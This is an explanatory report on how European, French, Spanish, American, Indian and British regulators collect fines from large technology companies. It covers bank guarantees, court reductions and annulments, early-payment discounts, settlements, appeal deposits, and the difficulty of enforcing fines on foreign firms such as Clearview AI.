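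Guarantees also protect the EU budget. When a company provides one, the Commission does not hold the money during the appeal, so it owes no interest if it loses in court. This partly explains why its contingent liability for fines was only €2.3 billion at the end of 2025, when outstanding fines totalled €15.6 billion.

### Where the large technology fines stand

Two of the fines below are final, and Google has paid both. The older one is the shopping fine, which the General Court upheld in November 2021 and the Court of Justice upheld in September 2024, according to Gregersen's article for TjekDet.

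Most of the other fines date from 2024 or later. The Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion over music streaming in March 2024 and Meta €797 million later that year over Marketplace, its classified advertising service. In April 2025 it imposed the first DMA fines, which totalled €700 million for Apple and Meta together, according to JURIST's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta €700M for breaching Digital Markets Act* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that these were modest compared with earlier fines on American technology companies. Google's DMA fines consist of €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on app developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

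| Fine | Announced (€m) | Payment or guarantee | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, shopping search, 2017 | 2,420 | Paid in 2024 | Yes, September 2024 |
| Google, Android, 2018 | 4,343 | Guarantee, then paid in July 2026 | Yes, at €4,125m, July 2026 |
| Apple, music streaming, March 2024 | 1,800 | Required, form unconfirmed | No final judgment reported |
| Meta, Marketplace, 2024 | 797 | Required, form unconfirmed | No final judgment reported |
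| Apple and Meta, DMA, April 2025 | 700 | Required, form unconfirmed | No final judgment reported |
| Google, advertising technology, September 2025 | 2,950 | Guarantee | No final judgment reported |
| X, DSA, December 2025 | 120 | Provided, form unconfirmed | No, court cases filed in February 2026 |
| Google, DMA, July 2026 | 890 | Due around late October 2026, form unconfirmed | No, appeals filed in October 2026 |
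| Temu, DSA, 2026 | 200 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AliExpress, DSA, 2026 | 550 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

"Required" means that the deadline has passed and the law obliges the company to have paid or given a guarantee, but it does not prove that the company did so. The Commission does not routinely announce which option a company has chosen, so the details usually come from company accounts or journalists' questions. Temu and AliExpress are harder to classify because a company that does not appeal has to pay outright, and its fine then becomes final.

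Reports have confused payment with a bank guarantee most often in the case of X. The Commission fined the social media company €120 million on 5 December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. On 16 February 2026 the EU courts registered three challenges: one from X and its holding company, one from X.AI Holdings, and one from Elon Musk, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

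A month later, TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the payment. But the same article said X had complied with "one of two options", payment or a guarantee. Sumsub's *EU Confirms Elon Musk’s X Cooperated in €120m Fine* (2026) said only that X had met the deadline and had therefore done one or the other. A commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that the Commission could have presented payment of the fine as a victory. The Commission's silence would be easier to understand if X had given a guarantee, but it does not settle the question. The evidence supports the claim that X met its obligation in March 2026, but not the claim that it paid the €120 million.

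Whether X pays in cash or provides a bank guarantee makes no difference to the collection share, since the money would still be refundable. Having that security matters more for X than for Google. X lost €753 million in 2022, according to Irish media reports cited by Tech Policy Press, and a company with losses on that scale might be unable to pay by the time a case ends. With cash or a guarantee in place, the Commission no longer depends on X's finances.

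The fines in the table add up to €14.8 billion, or €16.3 billion with the 2019 AdSense fine, which the General Court annulled and the Commission is trying to restore. Google's two payments come to €6.5 billion without interest, so about 40% of the €16.3 billion has been collected, compared with 0.4% of all Irish data protection fines. The Commission's share could be somewhat higher if Temu or AliExpress has accepted its fine and paid. These totals leave out other Commission fines on technology companies, such as Intel's.

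Published totals can hide these differences. In *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*, a Reuters report from July 2026, Foo counted six Commission competition fines against Google, totaling €10.38 billion. That total is correct only if the Android fine is counted at its reduced amount and the AdSense fine at zero. The six fines as announced came to €12.1 billion.

Within the group, the share collected depends mostly on the age of the fine. The Commission has collected 79% of the €8.3 billion in fines it imposed on Google from 2017 to 2019, but no confirmed amount from fines imposed since 2024. Google does not owe the remaining €1.7 billion from the older fines, because the General Court cut the Android fine by €218 million and annulled the AdSense fine.

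## Fines reduced or annulled by courts

Courts have left in place about 87% of the combined value of six closed competition fines that the Commission imposed on Microsoft, Google and Qualcomm. Google's two fines make up three-quarters of the announced total, so they largely determine this share. Two other large cases, one against Intel and one against Google over AdSense, are still open and will almost certainly lower it.

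### The closed cases

| Fine | Announced (€m) | Final (€m) | Share surviving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, media player and technical information, 2004 | 497 | 497 | 100% | Upheld in 2007 |
| Microsoft, browser choice, 2013 | 561 | 561 | 100% | Microsoft did not appeal |
| Google, shopping search, 2017 | 2,420 | 2,420 | 100% | Upheld in 2021 and 2024 |
| Qualcomm, payments to Apple, 2018 | 997 | 0 | 0% | Annulled in 2022 |
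| Google, Android, 2018 | 4,343 | 4,125 | 95% | Cut in 2022, upheld in 2026 |
| Qualcomm, predatory pricing, 2019 | 242 | 239 | 99% | Cut in 2024, apparently final |
| **Total** | **9,060** | **7,842** | **87%** | |

The table leaves out two penalties that the Commission imposed on Microsoft for failing to comply with the 2004 decision. The General Court cut the larger one from €899 million to €860 million in 2012. Including both would raise the total share by about one percentage point.

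The Commission chose not to appeal over the €997 million Qualcomm fine, according to Kar-Gupta and Foo (2024), in *EU court confirms Qualcomm's antitrust fine, with minor reduction*. The case over Qualcomm's smaller fine is probably finished too. The company had the right to a further appeal, but its July 2026 quarterly report listed no EU fine among its legal proceedings (Qualcomm, 2026). Leaving out the smaller fine would change the total by less than half a point.

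Counting cases gives a rougher picture than counting euros. Courts left three of the six fines unchanged, reduced two by about 5% or less, and annulled one entirely. The share upheld is therefore 50% if only unchanged fines count, and 83% if reduced fines count too.

One or two judgments can move the share by value a long way:

| Cases counted | Survival share |
|---|---|
| The six closed cases | 87% |
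| The same, if the courts had upheld Qualcomm's €997m fine | 98% |
| The same, if the courts had annulled the Android fine | 41% |
| The four cases that do not involve Google | 56% |
| The six, plus Intel at its current €237m | 80% |
| The six, plus Intel at €237m and AdSense at zero | 70% |

Six cases are also too few to predict the outcome of the next one. Courts upheld at least 95% of the amount in five of the six. Even if these were a random sample of all such fines, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that courts uphold that much of a fine would run from 36% to over 99%.

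### Intel and AdSense

In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to push its rival AMD out of the market for computer processors. The General Court dismissed Intel's appeal in 2014. The Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled the fine and most of the decision in January 2022. The Commission lost its appeal against that ruling in October 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025).

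Most of the case concerned rebates that Intel gave to computer makers. The Commission had tested whether a competitor as efficient as Intel could have matched those rebates without making a loss. The General Court found errors in that test and held that the Commission had not shown the rebates were likely to harm competition. The Commission had also failed to properly consider how long the rebates lasted and how much of the market they covered, according to Slaughter and May's *General Court annuls European Commission's 2009 €1.06 billion fine on Intel*.

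A smaller part of the decision survived, covering restrictions that Intel had imposed on HP, Acer and Lenovo over the use of AMD's processors. In September 2023 the Commission fined Intel €376 million for these alone. In December 2025 the General Court reduced the fine to €237 million, because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and some of the restrictions were 12 months apart. The court did not find the 2023 decision unlawful, but EU judges can change the amount of a fine without such a finding.

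Intel's current fine is 22% of the original, and it could still change because Intel has appealed again. The EU published notice of the appeal in April 2026, according to MLex's *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published* (2026). A calculation made after the 2014 judgment would have counted the whole original fine as upheld.

The outcome of the AdSense case could also change for a second time. Google's AdSense for Search service places search ads on other companies' websites. Until 2009, Google's template contracts barred many of these companies from using rival ad services on the sites covered. Later versions reserved the best positions for Google's ads and required sites to get Google's approval before changing how they displayed competing ads. The Commission fined Google €1,494 million in 2019, three years after Google had removed the clauses.

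The General Court annulled Google's €1.5bn AdSense fine in September 2024, mainly because of how the Commission had assessed the contracts' length. It also held that the Commission had not shown that the clauses deterred innovation, strengthened Google's dominance or may have harmed consumers (The Brussels Times, *EU court annuls €1.5bn fine against Google over advertising platform*). At a hearing in July 2026, the Commission argued that this set the burden of proof too high, while Google maintained that rivals could compete for each contract when it came up for renewal (Hirst, 2026, *Google's €1.5bn AdSense fine should be reinstated, EU's top court told*).

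On 12 November 2026 Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, sided with the Commission, saying the General Court was wrong to require a separate check of each contract. Rather than restoring the fine, she recommended sending the case back to the General Court to consider Google's remaining arguments and set the amount. The fine would have to be lower than the original because the Commission did not contest the part of the 2024 judgment that covered 2016, according to *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine* (Rijo, 2026).

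The judges do not have to follow Kokott's advice, but they usually follow such advice and are due to rule in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Setback for Google as EU Court adviser backs $1.7b antitrust fine* (2026). The first complaint reached the Commission in January 2010, and the case will stay open even longer if the judges agree with her.

If the courts restored the whole AdSense fine and Intel's fine stayed at its current amount, 82% of the total fined in all eight cases would survive. The share is therefore likely to be between about 70% and 82%, below the 87% for the closed cases alone.

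### Other Commission fines

From May 2004 to August 2024, the Commission imposed more than €42 billion in fines under its main antitrust regulation, and the courts upheld about €37 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). The upheld share, 88%, is almost the same as for the closed technology cases.

The match is inexact because the Commission's total combines fines for cartels (secret agreements between competitors) with fines in other antitrust cases, including most of the technology fines above. The €37 billion probably also includes fines that nobody appealed, and perhaps some that were still in court. The General Court annulled the AdSense fine a few weeks after the count ended. If the Commission had counted that fine as upheld, the share would now be about 85%.

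The fines on Microsoft, Intel, Qualcomm, Google and Apple in that period came to about €12.9 billion. By August 2024 the courts had removed about €2.3 billion of that, leaving 82% in place. Subtracting both amounts from the Commission's totals gives a rough estimate of 90% for all other companies. The calculation uses rounded totals and ignores Intel's replacement fine, so the gap could be a few percentage points smaller or larger. There is no sign in these figures that technology companies do dramatically better in court than other defendants.

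Courts would probably leave a large share of the value of cartel fines intact even if the Commission prepared all its cases equally well. Cartel members often admit their part in return for a lower fine, so they have less to appeal. Cartel fines are also spread over more companies, so a single court defeat for the Commission rarely changes the average much. All the Commission's cartel fines from 2017 to April 2021 totalled €4.6 billion before any court changes (European Commission, 2021), while three fines on Google from 2017 to 2019 totalled €8.3 billion.

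### When courts cut a fine but do not cancel it

A court can reject part of a regulator's case without reducing the fine in proportion. The Android decision covered three kinds of restriction: on which apps phone makers installed, on selling phones with unapproved versions of Android, and on sharing Google's advertising revenue. The General Court rejected the finding on revenue sharing but reduced the fine by only 5%. It held that the remaining practices still formed a single infringement with a common strategy, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed.

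In March 2020 the French competition authority fined Apple €1.1 billion over its dealings with distributors and independent retailers. It also fined two wholesalers, Tech Data (€76.1 million) and Ingram Micro (€62.9 million), according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Apple, Tech Data et Ingram Micro sanctionnés* (2020). The Paris court of appeal cut Apple's fine to €372 million in October 2022, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Apple wins 2/3 cut in French antitrust fine to 372 million euros* (2022).

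The court threw out the charge that Apple had fixed retail prices. It also shortened the period covered by the charge that Apple had restricted which customers the wholesalers could supply. It upheld the finding that Apple had exploited retailers that depended on it, according to Digital TV Europe's *Apple's record antitrust fine reduced by two thirds on appeal* (2022). As in the Android case, the court rejected one of three charges completely, but here the fine fell by two-thirds.

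Both sides appealed. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the authority was concerned about keeping its penalties a deterrent, while Apple wanted to pay nothing. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, rejected all the appeals in its *Arrêt du 13 mai 2026* (2026). That left the three companies with combined fines of about €400 million, down from €1.2 billion, according to MLex's *Apple, wholesalers see French ruling on retailers upheld by higher-tier court* (2026). eBizcuss, the retailer whose complaint started the case, filed it in April 2012 and went into liquidation the following month.

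Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion in December 2021 for favouring sellers who used Amazon's logistics service. A court in Rome reportedly rejected a 50% increase the authority had applied when calculating the fine, which would reduce it to about €752 million, though that amount may not be final.

A mistake in calculating a fine can also lead to only a small reduction. The General Court upheld the finding that Qualcomm had engaged in predatory pricing by selling chips below cost to drive out a competitor. It reduced the fine by 1.4% because the Commission had departed from its own guidelines on calculating fines, according to Clifford Chance's *Qualcomm Case* (2024).

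### Amazon in Luxembourg and OpenAI in Italy

Courts overturned two well-known data protection fines within a week of each other in March 2026, for reasons that had little to do with whether the companies had broken the rules.

The larger fine was Amazon's €746 million penalty from 2021. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, had found that Amazon used people's data for targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. Amazon relied on "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. On 12 March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court agreed with the CNPD that this ground did not apply and that Amazon had not informed users properly at the time.

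The court nevertheless annulled the fine. After the CNPD's decision, the Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023 that authorities may impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. The CNPD had not analysed whether Amazon was at fault, so the case went back to it. It can now examine that question and impose the same fine or a different one, so Amazon, like Intel, may still have to pay something.

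By the time of the hearing, Amazon had already changed its practices as the decision required, so the court had nothing left to decide on that order. The CNPD presents this compliance as the main result of its work. It has an interest in doing so after losing a fine of €746 million, but the court itself found that Amazon had complied.

Companies could make the same argument about fault in appeals against Irish fines from before December 2023, including Meta's €1.2 billion fine. It would succeed only if the Irish regulator had failed to assess intention or negligence. Article 83 of the GDPR already listed both among the factors to consider, so a regulator that considered each factor carefully should have a stronger defence than the CNPD had.

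Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about this. It also found that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante properly of a data breach and had no age checks to protect children. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, holding that Italy lacked jurisdiction.

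A jurisdictional problem could have arisen because OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, making Ireland's regulator the lead authority. A task force of European regulators had said that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing breaches to the lead authority, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). A court can rule on jurisdiction without deciding whether the company broke the law, so the annulment does not clear OpenAI as a ruling on the evidence would.

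Within weeks of the Garante temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, age verification, and a way to opt out of having data used for training. It made these changes more than a year before the fine, so the fine cannot have caused them.

In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum article, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", would therefore be wrong if it covered all generative AI companies. The text limits the claim to the period when generative AI first reached the public, but even that is doubtful, since the Garante first acted against Replika in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release.

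### Regulators' mistakes or defendants' money

These results could mean that regulators overreach or make mistakes, or that companies with enough money for lawyers can find a procedural flaw in almost any decision. The first explanation fits the competition cases better, although many of the mistakes were failures of proof, which do not mean that the regulator had no case.

The Commission's losses concerned Intel's rebates, Qualcomm's payments to Apple, the revenue-sharing part of the Android case and the AdSense contracts. In each, a dominant company secured exclusivity or favourable treatment from its business partners, and the General Court found that the Commission had not properly shown the effect on competitors. Fortune's *Qualcomm 1 billion antitrust fine victory another blow to EU push* (2022) reports that, in Qualcomm's case, the court held that the Commission had not considered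 all the relevant facts and had not proved that the payments discouraged Apple from buying rival chips for certain iPads. Fines for this kind of conduct seem more likely to be reduced or annulled than fines for a company favouring its own service, as in the shopping case.

The Commission may not be at fault every time a court annuls a fine. If the Court of Justice follows Advocate General Kokott in the AdSense case, the error will have been the General Court's. The General Court also ruled against Intel in 2014 and for it in 2022, after the Court of Justice told it to look at Intel's arguments again. Some of these annulments reflect disagreement among judges about how much proof the law requires.

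Companies that challenge fines on procedural grounds have had mixed results. Apple claimed that the French authority had relied on documents Apple had no chance to debate, but the Cour de cassation found that the authority had attached all of them to papers it sent the companies. Intel argued unsuccessfully that the Commission should have sent it a new statement of objections before fining it again. In the Android case, the General Court agreed with Google that the Commission should have given it a hearing on a test like the one in Intel's case, but the Court of Justice rejected Google's complaints about how the General Court had then set the fine. Qualcomm had more success. The General Court annulled its fine both because the Commission had violated its rights of defence, in part by not properly recording interviews with other companies, and because of problems with the evidence.

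The two data protection cases support the second explanation better, because neither company won on whether its practices were lawful. The rules on fault and jurisdiction still matter, though. A fault requirement protects companies that could not have known they were breaking the law, and jurisdiction rules stop several countries from fining a company for the same thing. The CNPD's mistake is also easier to excuse because the Court of Justice clarified the fault requirement more than two years after the CNPD's decision.

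Money probably helps a company most by letting it keep appealing. Intel lost its first appeal and has been in dispute with the Commission over the same conduct for 17 years. With more than €1 billion at stake, even a modest chance of success justifies the legal costs. A small company with a €100,000 fine and an equally good argument might give up after the first defeat. The figures here cannot measure that difference, because nearly all the defendants are large.

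The choice of which fines to appeal also affects the survival share. Leaving out Microsoft's 2013 fine, the only one in the table that the company accepted, lowers the share from 87% to 86%. The effect can be much greater among smaller fines. A survival share calculated today for Irish data protection fines would be close to 100%, because it would consist mostly of uncontested fines and exclude some €4 billion in fines still awaiting judgment.

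Regulators also choose which cases to pursue. An authority that fined companies only when it was almost certain to win would have nearly all its fines upheld, but it would let many harder cases go. A few annulments are normal when an authority tests what the law covers, especially for new kinds of conduct. They are more worrying when the courts keep finding the same weakness, as the General Court has with the Commission's evidence on exclusivity.

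## Where fines are paid quickly

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, received €38.9 million from fines in 2025, after refunds, according to its annual report, *Memoria Anual 2025*. It announced €48.1 million in fines that year. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced €4.04 billion in fines in the six years to the end of 2025, but over that period it collected just over half of what the AEPD received in 2025.

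Both authorities apply the GDPR, but part of the difference comes from national law, which determines when a company has to pay and how it can appeal. Another part comes from the size of the fines, since few Spanish fines are large enough to justify years in court. France is a better comparison with Ireland because it has fined Google hundreds of millions of euros.

### France: one court, and no automatic suspension

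In France, challenging an administrative decision does not normally suspend it. A company fined by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, therefore owes the money while its appeal is pending, much as it would with a European Commission fine. It can ask a judge for a suspension, but it has to show that the matter is urgent and that the decision's legality is in serious doubt. Google would probably struggle to show urgency, because it can easily afford to pay and wait for a refund.

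Appeals against CNIL fines go straight to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, so there is only one round of litigation. In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million for not telling Android users clearly how it used their data and not getting valid consent for personalised advertising. The court upheld the fine 17 months later (*RGPD : le Conseil d'État rejette le recours dirigé contre la sanction*, 2020).

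The next case was even quicker. On 7 December 2020 the CNIL fined two Google companies a total of €100 million over advertising cookies, small files that track people's browsing. Google appealed on 29 January 2021 and filed its last written arguments on 10 January 2022, according to the judgment of the Conseil d'État (2022). The court rejected the appeal 18 days later, less than 14 months after the fine. It considered the amount proportionate, particularly given Google's large profits from advertising cookies. Ireland fined WhatsApp five months before that ruling, and that case is still open.

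The cookie rules come from a separate EU directive on privacy in electronic communications, so France's CNIL did not have to agree on its decision with other countries' regulators, a step that has delayed Irish cases. Google therefore had no binding decision from the European Data Protection Board to challenge in a second court.

The French court's speed matters more for the share of fines collected than the duty to pay during an appeal, because refundable payments do not count as collected. In the earlier example of a regulator with steady fines and five-year cases, the share was 17% after six years. If each case took 18 months, the share would be about 75%, even if companies paid nothing until the final ruling.

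In a larger case, the CNIL fined Google €325 million on 1 September 2025 for placing advertisements among Gmail users' emails and for setting cookies without valid consent. It was acting on an August 2022 complaint from the privacy group noyb, according to CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025). Google appealed, as Newman (2026) reported in *Google seeks to overturn record French €325M privacy fine*.

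That fine makes up two-thirds of the €486.8 million in fines that the CNIL imposed in 2025, a total given in its *Sanctions and corrective measures*. The share of the 2025 fines that France eventually collects therefore depends mostly on one appeal. If Google has paid and the court annuls the fine, the state will have to refund €325 million.

When only one court hears appeals, its mistakes are also harder to correct. Intel lost its first appeal against its original Commission fine, and would have had to pay it in full if it could not have appealed again. The French court upheld Google's first two fines in full, but two cases are too few to show how often it upholds CNIL decisions.

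### Spain: discounts for admitting the breach and paying early

Spain gives companies a reason not to contest a fine at all. Its law on administrative procedure, published in the official gazette as *Ley 39/2015, de 1 de octubre, del Procedimiento Administrativo Común* (2015), offers two discounts:

- at least 20% off the proposed fine for admitting the breach
- at least 20% off for paying before the authority makes its decision

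A company can combine the discounts and pay 60% of the proposed fine if it gives up any administrative appeal. The authority has to state the discounts when it opens the case, so the company knows what it would cost to end the case quickly before it has spent much on lawyers.

A company that takes both discounts on a proposed fine of €100 million pays €60 million. If contesting the fine would not delay payment, it would make financial sense only if the company thought its chance of losing was below 60%. This ignores legal costs and assumes that the courts either uphold the whole fine or cancel it. If a five-year appeal suspended the fine without interest, as is probably the case in Ireland, and the company could earn 3% a year on the money, contesting would make sense up to a 70% chance of losing. Early-payment discounts therefore work less well where an appeal suspends the fine.

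A Spanish company that contests a fine does not have to pay while it can still appeal to the AEPD itself. The AEPD took an average of 62 days to decide such appeals in 2025. After that, the fine is enforceable. If the company says it will go to court, the AEPD can suspend the fine provisionally, but the suspension ends if the company misses the filing deadline or files its case without asking the court for a suspension. If the company does ask, the judge decides whether to grant one.

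The AEPD's accounts show how much money arrives under these rules.

| AEPD fines in 2025 | €m |
|---|---|
| Fines imposed | 48.1 |
| Fine debts entered in the accounts | 60.8 |
| Payments towards those debts | 33.1 |
| Payments towards debts from earlier years | 9.7 |
| Refunds | 3.8 |
| Receipts after refunds | 38.9 |

By the end of the year, companies and other organisations had paid 54% of the debts entered in the accounts. This is a better measure of collection than dividing the receipts by the fines imposed, which gives 81%, because some of the receipts came from earlier fines. The debts exceed the fines imposed, probably because some fines from 2024 became payable only in 2025. The final share paid is likely to be higher than 54%, since debts entered in December had only weeks to be settled, although successful appeals could reduce it.

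Refunds came to 9% of the money the AEPD received from fines. The AEPD also paid €376,000 in interest after successful appeals, about 10% of the amount refunded. At 4% a year, that would mean it had held the money for two and a half years. In the same year it earned €1.48 million on its bank balances, four times what it paid in interest, so collecting early and sometimes repaying cost it little.

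These results would be harder to repeat with very large fines. The average Spanish fine in 2025 was €148,000, and the largest, against the airport operator Aena, was €10 million. Spain imposes more GDPR fines than any other European country but ranks sixth by their total value, according to the Spanish information security association ISMS Forum. Ireland has also collected most of its small fines.

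Spain's technology cases are small too. In one, the AEPD fined Yoti, a British online age-verification company, €500,000 for processing sensitive data without a valid justification, €250,000 for keeping data too long and €200,000 for using a pre-ticked consent box. These fines add up to €950,000, but the annual report gives the total as €1.3 million. It does not record whether Yoti has paid.

The discounts also make Spain's announced total harder to compare with other countries', because the AEPD's figures may already reflect them. Two of its cross-border fines were €48,000 and €32,000, which is what would be left of €80,000 and €40,000 after discounts of 40% and 20%. If companies routinely take the discounts and the AEPD reports the reduced amounts, it will appear to collect nearly everything even though it gave up as much as 40% of what it first proposed.

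A 40% discount on fines appears to cost Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, more than it would expect to lose in court, but the discount could still be worthwhile if it saves a great deal of time and staff. From 2020 to 2025, the Audiencia Nacional, the court that hears most challenges to AEPD decisions, ruled fully against the authority in only 12% of its rulings and partly against it in another 9%. These figures do not show how often companies overturn fines, because individuals brought nearly half of the cases decided in 2025, often after the authority had rejected their complaints. The AEPD also has a backlog, which gives it good reason to accept less money in exchange for shorter cases. In 2025 its penalty cases took an average of 551 days from accepting a complaint to a decision, up from 420 the year before, while complaints rose by 64%.

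### United States: the company agrees to the amount first

The largest American privacy penalties against technology companies have been settlements. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, and Facebook paid the full amount that month.

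In American settlements, the company and the agency resolve most of their dispute before the agency announces the fine. Facebook had already agreed to the amount of its fine when the agency announced it, so the agency was almost certain to collect most of the money.

Google's settlement with Texas took about three years to reach. The state sued in 2022 over the company's collection of location data, its tracking of people who browsed in Incognito mode, and its use of biometric data such as faceprints. The two sides agreed in principle on $1.375 billion on 9 May 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the law firm that represented Texas. The state announced the signed agreement on 31 October, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). A collection share would count from 2025 and leave out the years of litigation. Anyone adding up press releases could also count the settlement twice,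 once in May and once in October.

The Texas Attorney General said no other state had obtained more than $93 million from Google over similar violations. That comparison shows Texas negotiated well, but not how much a court would have awarded. Google had won lower-court rulings in both cases earlier in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025). The parties then settled, so higher courts never decided whether those rulings were right, and companies with similar practices still do not know exactly what Texas law forbids.

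A settlement also reflects the risk of losing in court, though no one publishes the discount. Suppose a regulator could impose a €1 billion fine, expects 87% of it to survive, as in the closed Commission cases, and would wait five years for the money without interest. If money earns 3% a year, the fine is worth about €750 million to the regulator today, the same as an immediate settlement of that amount. The settlement would have a collection share of 100% and the fine 87%, but the regulator would not have obtained more by settling.

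Even an agreed sum may take years to arrive. In July 2024, Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition, agreeing to pay $500 million at first and $225 million in each of the next four years. At a 3% annual discount rate, those payments were worth about $1.34 billion at the time of the settlement, 5% less than the headline figure. Payments due by the end of 2026 total $950 million, so the collection share would then be 68% even if Meta had paid everything on time and had no appeal pending.

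Some of the money may go to the state's lawyers. Norton Rose Fulbright had three contracts with Texas under which it earned a fee only if the state won or settled. Each limited the fee to a percentage of the settlement or four times the firm's normal hourly charges, whichever was lower. In the Google case, the percentage could be worth between $137 million and $371 million, depending on which contract applied, according to Outlook Business' *Google to Pay Texas $1.375 Billion in Landmark Privacy-Tracking Settlement*. If the fee were $371 million, Texas would keep 73% of the announced amount, a loss that the share of fines collected does not show.

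### India: a deposit before the appeal

Under a 2023 change to India's competition law, a company must deposit 25% of a fine before it can appeal. Previously the appeal tribunal decided how much to require. When Google challenged a fine of 1,338 crore rupees (about $160 million) over Android, the tribunal asked for 10%. It upheld the fine in March 2023, five months after the competition authority had imposed it, and gave Google 30 days to pay the rest.

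A deposit gives the state some security if the company runs out of money, and it discourages appeals by companies that cannot spare the cash. It does much less to stop a rich company from profiting by delaying payment. If Meta earned 3% a year on its money and nothing on the deposit, a 25% deposit on its €1.2 billion Irish fine would reduce its gain from €36 million a year to €27 million. To remove the incentive to delay, Ireland would need to require most of the fine as a deposit or charge interest on the rest.

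Even a partial deposit can exceed the final fine. In March 2025 the Indian tribunal cut another Google fine, over app store payments, from 936 crore rupees to 217 crore. A 25% deposit would have been 234 crore, so the authority would have owed Google a refund of 17 crore even though it had won part of its case.

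## Fines on companies out of the regulator's reach

Deposits, bank guarantees and early-payment discounts work only on a company that takes part in the process. A company with no assets, office or staff in the country can ignore all of them, even after its fine is final and due. By October 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Two of those providers had paid a total of £135,000. Ofcom's online safety director gave these figures to a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026).

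The share collected is therefore about 2%. Ireland's share is lower, at 0.4%, but nearly all of the unpaid Irish money is awaiting a court decision, while most of the unpaid British fines are probably overdue.

### Why foreign courts do not collect fines

If a company with property in the UK doesn't pay a fine, Ofcom can ask a UK court for a judgment confirming the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the property. Ofcom calls this "relatively straightforward" in *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026).

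A UK judgment has no force of its own in another country, so the regulator would have to ask a court there to recognise it. Courts often recognise foreign judgments on private debts. If a British supplier wins a contract case against an American customer, an American court will normally make the customer pay. Fines are different, because courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws. The US Supreme Court stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

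American courts usually test whether a penalty punishes an offence against the public or compensates a private person for a loss. A regulator's fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so it will usually count as penal, even if the regulator calls it civil or administrative.

Countries can agree by treaty to enforce each other's fines, but no such treaty between the US and EU countries covers GDPR fines. According to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators Across Europe* (2025), a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board warned that GDPR fines might therefore be unenforceable abroad. The study suggested formal agreements between regulators, or treating serious breaches like cross-border crimes.

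A regulator has to find a company and deliver the papers before it can enforce a fine. Griffiths wrote that some providers had deliberately incorporated in places where the company register requires little information. Ofcom may then need help from foreign police forces and private investigators to identify a person or an asset to pursue.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that has collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells a facial recognition search to police forces. Five European regulators have fined it.

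| Country | Penalty | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20m | 2022 |
| UK | £7.5m | 2022 |
| Greece | €20m | 2022 |
| France | €20m, plus €5.2m for non-compliance | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5m | 2024 |

Clearview's penalties in euros total €95.7 million. A joint investigation by Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia found that the company had not paid any of it as of April 2025.

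Clearview did appeal against the British fine. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023, reasoning that UK data protection law did not cover services to foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back, so the fine is still in dispute. If the regulator wins, it will face the same difficulty as the other regulators in collecting from a company in New York.

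In October 2022 France's regulator, the CNIL, tried to increase the pressure on Clearview by giving it two months to stop collecting photographs of people in France and delete those it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late. In 2023 the CNIL imposed €5.2 million under that order. A daily penalty is a strong incentive for a company that expects to pay, but this one only added to the total Clearview had left unpaid.

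The Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver Greece's decision to Clearview, but no company representative came to receive it, according to an internal document from September 2024. The Greek authorities told Solomon that they could not register the fine for collection because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe.

Italy also got no answer through its consulate, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. In April 2025, Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian data protection authority, was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that an American judge could then issue an enforcement order, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. That seems optimistic, because the judge would still have to decide whether to enforce a foreign penalty, even if Clearview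 could no longer argue that it never received the papers.

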